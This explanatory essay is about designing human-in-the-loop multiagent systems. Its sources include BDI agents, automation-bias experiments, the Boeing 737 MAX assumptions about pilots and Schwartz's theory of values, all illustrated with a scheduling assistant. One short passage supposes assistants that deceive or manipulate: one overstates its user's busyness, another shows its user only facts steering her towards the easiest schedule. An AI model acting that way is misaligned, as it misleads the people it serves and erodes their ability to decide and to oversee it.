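# Human-in-the-loop multiagent systems: human values and behavioural reasoning in the design of trustworthy software

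## Systems in which software agents and people act together

In a multiagent system, several computer programs, called agents, interact, each with its own information, goals or owner. Engineers have designed such systems to sequence aircraft into an airport, share out electricity among charging cars and negotiate terms between buyers and sellers. People are usually involved too, whether they instruct the agents, approve or overrule their proposals, work beside them, or live with the results. A human-in-the-loop multiagent system is one that needs a person's decision or input at some point while it runs. Its behaviour therefore depends on what those people do, and their values determine whether it behaves well.

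### Agents and those who answer for them

An agent is software that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions towards goals with some independence. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey that later writers still treat as the classic source, lists four properties of an agent. An agent is autonomous, meaning it runs without a person directing each step. It has social ability, so it exchanges messages with other agents and possibly with people. It is reactive, so it notices changes and responds in time. It is also pro-active, so it takes steps towards its goals even when nothing has prompted it.

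The field has never settled on a single definition. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from France's data protection authority, cites an OECD report of February 2026 that identified around ten. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains, largely fairly, that much of the newer vocabulary renames things researchers had defined by the mid-1990s. Still, it remains unclear exactly what counts as an agent. Botti counts a thermostat as a simple one, since it senses the temperature, compares it with the set point and switches the heater. But a thermostat doesn't communicate with other agents or people, so it would fail Wooldridge and Jennings's test of social ability. Agents also vary in how independent they are, and the interesting cases are those where the person who gave the instruction can no longer predict each action.

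A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations and software agents that interact under shared norms, which are the obligations, prohibitions and permissions that members expect one another to respect. Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who answers for what it does. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as a duo in which the agent provides automation and the principal is accountable, with accountability increasing as the agent becomes more autonomous. One possible reason is that a person who lets software act unsupervised has chosen to do so and cannot afterwards blame the software. This is a rule about who ought to answer, not a finding, and it leaves open what to do when the principal had no practical means of seeing what the agent was doing.

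### A personal assistant and a busy week

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that includes nearly all of this. The paper is part of a report by the AAMAS community, the researchers around the main conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. In the example, a person uses an assistant that runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more. The assistant can access the user's calendar, email and other services to schedule meetings, draft messages and make arrangements with others. The user asks it to organise a busy week of work commitments, family responsibilities and personal activities. The user states some preferences outright, and the assistant has to infer the rest from earlier weeks.

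The idea of software that acts on a person's behalf is old. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their survey with a digital assistant that spots an email accepting the user's conference paper and, unprompted, starts comparing travel options. They were careful not to promise such an assistant soon. Language models have since made it practical, and the difficulties it raises have become practical problems too.

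The user in this example, Joan, has two children, a project review on Friday, and a colleague, Tom, who needs an hour with her before then. Joan and Tom each have a software assistant. Joan's week already involves two principals, two agents, and several people who have no agent in the matter, including her partner, whose appointments appear in the family's shared calendar.

In purely multiagent terms, Joan is one more agent. Mirsky and colleagues accept this but add that people have particular limits and abilities. Joan gets tired, answers late, changes her mind and keeps no exact list of what she wants. Reserving the word "agent" for the software is clearer.

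### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a long-standing account of how an agent gets from a request to a booking. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, perhaps wrongly. Desires are outcomes it would like to bring about, and they may conflict. Intentions are what it has committed to pursuing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planners. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out how to turn it into working software.

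Suppose Joan's assistant were a BDI agent. It believes that she is free on Tuesday at 17:00 and on Thursday at 10:00. It desires an hour with Tom before Friday and late afternoons free for the children. It adopts the intention of meeting on Thursday at 10:00 and sends the invitation. In Rao and Georgeff's design, the program repeats a loop in which it reads the queue of new events, generates options, selects some of them, adds those to its intentions, carries out the next action, collects any events that have arrived meanwhile, and drops any intention that it has fulfilled or that has become impossible. When Tom's assistant replies that Tom is away on Thursday, Joan's assistant drops the intention but keeps the desire for an hour with Tom. On the next round it generates another option, Tuesday at 17:00, which conflicts with the desire to keep late afternoons free.

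Rao and Georgeff argued that an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires, because deliberation takes time and the world changes in the meantime. If an assistant needs thirty seconds to plan the week and starts over at each new message, it never books anything when messages arrive every twenty seconds. But if it never reconsiders, it sends Joan to a meeting Tom has cancelled. An intention is a commitment that the agent keeps until it has a definite reason to give it up.

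The air-traffic system OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. Its sequencing agent kept to a landing order until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its slot. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate. The published account dates from when OASIS was still on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data, so it is stronger evidence that the scheme could keep up with real traffic than that it outperformed the alternatives.

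Rao and Georgeff kept beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data structures partly because this helps when a system must communicate with humans. If Joan asks why the assistant chose Thursday, it can look up the answer in those structures.

The assistant that Mirsky and colleagues have in mind need not work like this. A bare language model has no separate store of beliefs or commitments, and it generates its next action from the text it is working with. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that such an agent's intentions are only implicit and that an observer reads them into its behaviour. Two of the paper's examples could easily happen to Joan. In one, an agent asked to book flights to a conference picks a return after the last session, but when asked again, it picks one on the morning of the final day because that seat is on sale. In the other, an agent has to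 make an appointment with someone who is unavailable, and it makes one with somebody else instead of trying another day. Nothing in the system recorded that the appointment had to be with that person but could be moved to another day.

These two examples are illustrations rather than measurements, and careful instructions would prevent both mishaps. Dignum and Dignum reply that users forget to mention things. That is true, but as they admit, it was always true with BDI agents too. In their view, the difference is that a BDI agent with no suitable action would stop and ask, while a language model nearly always produces something.

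BDI agents are clear but narrow. Botti points out that a hard-coded one is limited to a fixed library of plans, whereas a language model can take an instruction nobody foresaw, break it into steps and carry them out. Some designs try to combine these strengths. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes designs in which a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions within a BDI framework. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) locates the intentions of current agents in their structured plans and queued tool calls, and places a filter, such as a feasibility check or a person's approval, at the point where a candidate goal becomes a commitment. The contrast is therefore less stark than Dignum and Dignum draw it, provided developers build that structure in. Joan, or another program, can inspect a queued plan and stop it, but can do little about a plan that exists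 only as a tendency in the model's output.

### Where the person stands

*Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) draws on earlier work with small drones to distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person makes the decisions at key points while the system runs. For example, Joan's assistant drafts the invitation to Tom and waits for her approval. With a human on the loop, the system runs largely by itself while a person supervises and can take over. The assistant sends the invitation, and Joan sees it in a log and can withdraw it. In human-machine teaming, the person and the software share goals and adjust to each other as they work. The assistant might notice that Joan has begun blocking out time for the review, start clearing the hours around it, and adapt as she corrects it.

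People often use "human in the loop" loosely for all of these, but the distinction matters most when the person does nothing. If Joan doesn't respond, the invitation is held back when she is in the loop and goes out when she is on the loop. In a team, the assistant has to work out what her silence means.

On-the-loop supervision depends heavily on the person's attention. Pfister cites data from owners of cars with automated driving, whose attention to the road dropped as soon as they switched the automation on. Calendar users may differ from drivers, but they are unlikely to watch a log of meeting invitations more closely than drivers watch a motorway. Teaming has a different drawback, which is that software must observe a person to adapt to them. In a factory this can mean tracking position, movement and even breathing. For Joan it might mean tracking her reply times and the tone of her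 messages. Pfister presents seamless teaming as a research goal, so for now most of what assistants do will fall under the other two arrangements, often both in the same week.

Other people are also involved, and Joan herself has more than one role. Mirsky and colleagues list the roles of supervisor, operator, peer and bystander. Joan is an operator when she types her request and a supervisor when she checks what the assistant did overnight. Tom is a peer, who negotiates the hour on equal terms. Joan's partner is a bystander, who is outside the loop, has asked for nothing and may not know that the assistant can read the shared calendar. A person's role helps determine what they are responsible for, what they can observe, and whether they are a party to the interaction at all.

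A scale from 1978, still the standard reference, ranks systems on ten levels by how decision authority is divided between the machine and the person. A single level does not show which functions are automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) considered which functions to automate and how far, since authority can differ between gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, one assistant might read all of Joan's email and rank her week for her, but send nothing without her approval. Another might see only which hours are free and book them without asking. It makes little sense to ask which is more automated, because they pose different risks. The first is a greater risk to her partner's privacy, while the second is more likely to book an evening she wanted to keep free.

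Software can also gain authority without the person losing any, although a single scale suggests otherwise. An assistant that gathers more information can leave Joan better placed to decide. But her work does change. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation alters what people do and does not merely take over from them. Joan used to arrange her week and now reads proposals for it, a different task in which she can make different mistakes.

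### What the calendar does not contain

Thursday is no longer an option, and Tuesday at 17:00 is during the time Joan keeps for her children. The calendar alone can't determine whether the review or the children should take priority. That depends on her values, which are the lasting, general ideas of what is desirable that people use to judge actions and outcomes. Ajmeri and colleagues note that people are generally thought to hold much the same values but rank them differently, so Tom might well decide differently with an identical calendar.

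Other people's values matter as soon as the assistant writes to anyone. Suppose it explains to Tom's assistant that Wednesday is impossible because Joan's partner has an appointment at the clinic. The explanation is true and helpful, but it reveals something that was not Joan's to tell. Dignum and Dignum describe a variant in which someone wants to avoid a visitor and has their agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The host's agent does not know, so it asks the visitor and gives the request as its reason. Older agent languages had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me", but in ordinary language the recipient often has to use tact to judge which is meant.

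Joan's behaviour is not always a reliable guide to what she wants. She approves an evening meeting without reading the request, her ninth that morning, and the assistant may record that she likes evening meetings. She accepted late calls all last month because of a deadline, and her calendar shows the calls but not whether the reason for them has passed. Asking her more questions would help up to a point, but Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that passing a decision to someone who lacks the context or time to make it achieves little. *From Intelligent Agents to Trustworthy Human-Centred Multiagent Systems* (Divband Soorati, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) reports the same tension in work on agents that negotiate for their users. Such an agent has to ask about its user's preferences, which researchers had usually assumed it knew, and the questions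 that would secure a better deal also bother the user.

Some participants in the exchange may also not be candid. Tom's assistant may overstate how full his week is, and Joan's may show her only the facts that steer her towards the schedule that is easiest to arrange. What information does the software need about Joan, Tom and the others, and what would make it deserve their trust?

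## Why the design must include a model of the people

A developer could build Joan's assistant without writing down anything about Joan. The assistant would make proposals, she would accept or refuse them, and the specification would cover only the software. The argument against building it this way has four premises:

1. What the whole system does depends on what its people do.
2. People depart from the written procedure, and they do so in regular ways.
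3. Whether an outcome is right depends on the values of the people it affects, and instructions rarely state those values.
4. A design with no explicit human model still contains a tacit one, usually of a user who is attentive, consistent and fully informed.

A human model is the set of assumptions built into a system, stated or unstated, about what people know, want and will do. If developers can't avoid making such assumptions, they would do better to write them down and test them, provided the mistakes that testing would prevent are serious enough to justify the effort of testing. That condition is easy to accept for an aircraft and doubtful for a thermostat, with an assistant that books meetings somewhere in between.

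### The same software with different people

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy constant and changed the task. Participants picked out fake hotel reviews or classified pictures of birds, with an AI's prediction beside each item. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds. Compared with using the AI alone, involving people lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the reviews and raised it by seventeen on the birds. Nobody could have predicted either result from the AI's accuracy.

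Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI's advice. Their wider data fit this. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when the person was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

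The kind of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes, this could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as Joan does when she approves a draft.

Most of these experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things and did not generate text. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, covers only generative AI. They had AI agents search the literature and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (average effect size 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI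 alone (−0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average is a good forecast for any particular system. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Because they accepted only peer-reviewed work, the models in the data are probably older than the ones people use today.

How people and AI share the work may explain some of the variation. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined separate diagnoses from several people and several AI systems, rather than asking one person to approve one machine's answer. The study used over 40,000 diagnoses of more than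 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than either professionals or AI systems alone, because people and machines made different errors, which partly cancelled out.

Joan's week involves several people and two assistants, so the dependence on people probably goes further. Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, in *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, argue that when many people and machines with different preferences interact, simplifying each agent does not make the whole system predictable. People's behaviour can also become part of the software. In one example, a security-camera operator corrects a system that flags possible intruders. The system treats the corrections as true, so it learns the operator's prejudices and then confirms them.

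### Patterns in what people get wrong

People depart from procedure in patterns rather than at random, so developers cannot allow for it with a safety margin alone. The best-known pattern is automation bias, a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but twelve of the other forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even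 they got most of the images with wrong suggestions wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so a hospital could not use these figures to forecast its own error rate.

Something similar happens when people supervise software agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, had an error that an automatic check caught in another third, and had an error that the check missed in the rest. Everyone was warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 errors it missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

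They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of that gap is probably time spent on the repair, but time spent was still a better guide to whether people had dealt with the error than how sure they felt. If Joan approves a booking after two seconds, how quickly she responded may be more informative than the approval itself.

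People can also trust software too little, rejecting automated advice even when it is the better guide, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Developers therefore can't assume that users will always trust the software too much.

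Developers can, however, find out what makes each error more likely. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people reviewed labels suggested by AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Developers control how much effort a correction takes. Formal models of choice can turn findings like these into predictions about what a user will do.

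### What instructions leave out

Some schedules are wrong whatever people value, such as one that puts Joan in two meetings at once. After the assistant has excluded those, several possible schedules usually remain, and the choice among them depends on what people care about. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) points out that people cannot anticipate every situation, so they cannot settle all such choices in advance.

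Getting one agent's instructions right is not enough either. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) argue in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* that ethics is inherently a concern of the whole sociotechnical system, because it involves one party's concern for another and some notion of justice between them. An agent may correctly follow an unethical instruction or make mistakes in following a good one. They also distinguish principals, who act within the system, from the wider group of stakeholders, who have an interest in how it works. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient generally isn't, despite having the most at stake. Joan's partner is in a similar position.

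In their example, every phone in a library rings loudly for family calls because its owner ranks safety above quiet. Each phone does what its owner wants, but the library is unbearable. Inspecting the phones one at a time would not reveal the problem, because the noise affects readers whose preferences are not recorded on any of them.

The same person may also rank values differently in different settings. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe Charlie, who is visually impaired and whose agent shares pictures of the surroundings with friends when Charlie travels. Charlie accepts the loss of privacy for safety, but has no reason to share the pictures when a trusted friend comes along. An instruction to always share pictures while travelling would therefore be wrong on some trips.

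Murukannaiah and colleagues would have agents learn people's values from what they do. They doubt that asking people directly would work, citing evidence that answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict what people do in real life. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test this proposal, and automation bias makes it harder to carry out. Joan approves some requests without reading them, so the assistant needs some account of how her behaviour comes about before it can infer her values from her approvals.

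### The user nobody described

Developers who leave people out of the specification still rely on them to behave in certain ways. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that companies and regulators tell users to review and double-check what agents do, though users have almost no effective means of doing so. Developers who rely on this review assume a user who has time to read everything, understands the task and never tires of approving. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the widespread claim that putting a human in the loop automatically ensures oversight.

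Suppose Joan's assistant drafts 100 bookings and ten of them are wrong. If the developers count on her approval to catch mistakes, they are assuming, without having measured it, that she catches all ten. The participants in the coding experiment fixed 39% of the hidden errors. At that rate, Joan would catch about four and let six through. Her actual rate could be much higher or lower, since checking a booking is unlike checking code.

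An explicit model could start with one sentence, such as "Joan catches nine in ten wrong bookings when she receives no more than five proposals a day." Developers could test this claim by inserting known mistakes during a trial with consenting users. They could also keep a model inside the running assistant. Mirsky and colleagues propose that an agent record its hypotheses about a person, the evidence for them and how uncertain they are, so that people can inspect the record and the agent can revise it. Such a record raises concerns about privacy and manipulation, which is one reason to keep it no larger than the task requires.

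### The pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX assessment

Boeing wrote down its assumptions about people when it assessed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It operated when pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

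In its safety assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined the safety requirements for the equipment, procedures and training.

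Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, where it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. But it did not simulate the faults that might set MCAS off, such as a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor would also have triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the test pilots had to deal with only one of the symptoms that would occur together in a real failure.

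On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a sensor read about 20 degrees too high and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew countered it several times, and the captain then cut power to the stabiliser motor. The problem returned when the captain restored power, so the captain cut it again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, on October 29, a different crew faced the same fault. They countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

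On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 59 degrees higher than its counterpart. The flight data suggest that the crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the power appears to have been back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

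The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the certification process and reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Its seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, included requiring manufacturers to consider the effect of all possible alerts and developing robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots. FAA guidance had permitted Boeing's assumptions, and Boeing used them across all its models. As early as 2002, a joint study by the regulator and the industry had called for better ways to assess human responses.

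Pilot behaviour was not the only problem, since MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor. The NTSB was also working from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed that the report was not an analysis of the pilots' actions. Still, the case shows that a written model of human behaviour also has to be tested under the conditions people will face. Boeing's list described how pilots would respond to a moving stabiliser, but the simulator tests left out the alarms that would accompany it.

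### Would better interfaces and training be enough?

Instead of modelling the people, a project could spend the money on clearer displays and better training, and there is some evidence that training helps. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and a chance to change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task. The cadets had received some instruction in AI, but people who choose a military academy also differ from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training made the difference.

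Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with no planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare against.

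*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial of a changed interface with 72 physicians. Half of them saw a figure for the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the judgement of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is good evidence for better interfaces, but it does not seem to be evidence against modelling people, because the researchers built the display around an assumption that physicians do not match their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation.

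Without such tests, a sensible-looking interface can lead people to worse decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting a model's answer to 101 radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning helped most. A list of possible diagnoses increased the risk that radiologists would follow wrong advice, though one might expect it to encourage doubt.

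Training raises similar questions about what to teach and how long the effect lasts. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of hidden errors and advanced programmers 57.1%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants who had just seen a visible failure fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the next task. If they completed one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a warning can wear off quickly.

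The objection is a fair one against elaborate models. A page of tested assumptions may be enough for a simple system, and the money may then be better spent on the display. But a display of Joan's calendar can't show her what her partner would mind Tom knowing unless someone has asked.

### Would more capable agents make the person dispensable?

Some striking evidence supports removing the person from the loop. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, and models have improved greatly since then. When an AI is better at a task and people can't tell when it is wrong,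 asking them to approve each answer can make the results worse. In such cases, developers should give them a different job or take them out of that step.

But researchers established this by measuring what people did with the AI's advice. A developer who removes the approval step for this reason is relying on an explicit, tested human model. If the developer removes it because the agent seems clever, they are guessing, and might remove a person who was improving the results, as people did in the bird task.

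A more capable system can also leave people less able to help when they are needed. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Mitchell and colleagues trace a related worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are for the rare occasions when they must step in. As an agent becomes more reliable, developers who still expect someone to step in have more reason to check whether that person can.

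Performance scores also leave out much of what matters about Joan's week. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their comparisons cover only the measures researchers chose, and that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation. A diagnosis in a written case can be marked right or wrong, but whether a week with more time for the review and less for the children is better depends on whose values count and how much. Even if the assistant never asked for approval again, Joan would still give it instructions and live with the results. It would still have to work out what she means by a good week and how Tom is likely to respond to an offer of Tuesday at 17:00.

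## Human values and how software can represent them

To work out what Joan means by a good week, her assistant needs a record of what matters to her in a form a program can use. Psychologists have proposed theories of values since the 1930s, and people who build multiagent systems mostly borrow from Shalom Schwartz's theory.

### What counts as a value

In *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, Schwartz and Bilsky (1987) drew five recurring features from earlier definitions of values: values are concepts or beliefs, they concern desirable end states or ways of behaving, they hold across situations, they guide how people choose and judge, and people rank them by importance.

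Suppose Joan values caring for her family. She believes such care is good, and she holds this belief both at the office and on holiday. It leads her to avoid evening meetings and to think less of a manager who schedules them. She ranks caring for her family above professional success, but Tom may not.

Scholars disagree about what kind of thing a value is. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, compare ten definitions, which variously describe values as beliefs, conceptions, principles or convictions. They leave that question open and keep the idea most of the definitions share, that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable. This shared idea seems enough for representing values in software.

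It matters more to separate values from four things that an assistant could easily mistake for them. Joan's hour with Tom involves all four.

The hour itself is a goal, and the assistant can cross it off once they have met. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) credits the psychologist Kurt Lewin with the point that people never reach a value in this way, so an assistant that stored "family" as a goal might wrongly mark it as achieved after one dinner.

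Joan would rather have a half-hour call on Monday than a full hour on Tuesday at 17:00. This is a preference, a ranking of options that leaves out the reason. She might want to be with the children, or she might be tired by then. If the children spend Tuesday with their grandparents, only tiredness would still be a reason to avoid that time, so an assistant that knows only her preference can't tell whether it has changed.

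Joan's team expects everyone to answer an invitation within a day. This norm applies to a specific kind of action, and Joan may follow it without caring about it.

Finally, the children need to eat, whether or not anyone thinks it important. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz traces values to needs of this sort, namely those of individuals as organisms, people who have to coordinate, and groups that have to survive. On this account, values are how people put these needs into words so that they can pursue them together.

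### Compatible and opposed values

Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, each with its own motivational goal:

- **Self-direction:** independent thought and action
- **Stimulation:** novelty and challenge
- **Hedonism:** pleasure for oneself
- **Achievement:** success by social standards
- **Power:** status and control over people and resources
- **Security:** safety and stability
- **Conformity:** restraint from upsetting others or breaking social expectations
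- **Tradition:** respect for inherited customs
- **Benevolence:** the welfare of people one is close to
- **Universalism:** the welfare of all people and of nature

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One contrasts achievement and power with benevolence and universalism, and the other contrasts self-direction and stimulation with security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism overlaps with both achievement and stimulation.

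Joan's problem on Tuesday is a conflict along the first dimension. The project review involves achievement, and caring for the children involves benevolence. Schwartz uses this pair of values to explain what opposition means, since time spent on one's own success is often time not spent helping others. Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts between particular values, such as power and universalism, as near-universal.

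Samples from 67 nations support the circular structure. Researchers in 18 countries also added items that they thought the survey had missed, and these behaved like the existing values to which the researchers had assigned them. This is decent evidence that the list is broad, but because the researchers assigned each new item to an existing value in advance, the study was unlikely to reveal an eleventh. The number ten is also partly a matter of convenience, since Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum, and a later version of the theory divides it into 19 values.

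The circle also helps to predict how values change. Steinert reports that when one value becomes more important to people, its neighbours usually do too, while the opposite values lose importance. After the global financial crisis, for example, young Europeans moved away from hedonism and towards security and tradition. An assistant could use this pattern to make a first guess about Joan's values, but it could be wrong, because she may rank both achievement and benevolence highly.

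Schwartz also found that people tend to give more importance to values they can easily act on and less to those that circumstances block, although the reverse is true of power and security. This makes design harder, because an assistant that kept filling Joan's evenings with work might weaken the value it was neglecting, and she might then become content with the result.

### From a value to something a program can check

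The assistant cannot work out whether to accept Tuesday at 17:00 just from the fact that Joan ranks benevolence first. Tzeng and Dignum illustrate this gap between values and decisions with a factory that pollutes a region and also employs people there. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, both appealing to the same value, the good of the community.

Value sensitive design is the older tradition for closing this gap. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing it at the University of Washington around 1990. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and repeat them as the design changes. In the conceptual investigation, they identify who has a stake and which values are involved. In the empirical one, they interview and observe those people. In the technical one, they examine how existing technology helps or hinders those values, and design something that supports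 them. The method also considers people who never use the system, such as Joan's partner. Critics object that it defines values loosely, as whatever people consider important in life, so mere preferences can count as values.

Value sensitive design guides the people who make software. For the software itself to reason about values, it needs a data structure to represent them. It also needs grounding, which means defining a value in a particular setting as a property the software can check.

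*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes representing values as a value taxonomy, written V = (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes, some of which are labels for concepts, such as "fairness", and others properties that a program can test. E is a set of arrows, each from a more general concept to a more specific one. I assigns importance to nodes, here as a number from −1 (opposed) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as important as possible), though some nodes may not have one yet.

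The nodes and arrows form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. A concept can have several parents, so the graph need not be a tree. "Equal treatment", for instance, is a more specific form of both "equality" and "social justice". Property nodes can appear only at the bottom, as leaves. In Joan's case, "caring for family" might lead to "time with the children", and then to the property "no meeting after 16:30 on a school day".

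Importance is coherent when a parent's importance is an aggregate of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno place three conditions on the aggregate: the order of the children must not matter, a parent whose children all have the same importance must have that importance too, and raising a child's importance must never lower the parent's. The parent's importance therefore always lies between that of its least important child and that of its most important. The simple average meets all three conditions, and gives a parent 0.6 if its children are at 0.8 and 0.4.

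Software can also do this calculation in reverse to fill gaps, since people rarely want to rate every node. If the parent is rated 0.6 and one of its two children is rated 0.8, the other must be 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. But if a user rates the parent 0.9 and one child 0.1, the same calculation gives the other child 1.7, which is outside the scale. Osman and d'Inverno's published algorithm has no step to reject this, so a developer would need to add one. The coherence requirement applies to the software. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that people are not always coherent, and hope that software can help them become more so.

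A taxonomy keeps the same nodes and arrows in every context, but each context has its own importance numbers, and a property that is irrelevant in a context gets zero. During school holidays, the importance of the 16:30 rule might drop to zero and another property might take its place. This is in tension with Schwartz and Bilsky's idea that values hold across situations, and Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge the departure. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because Joan can care about her family all year even if her calendar needs different rules at different times.

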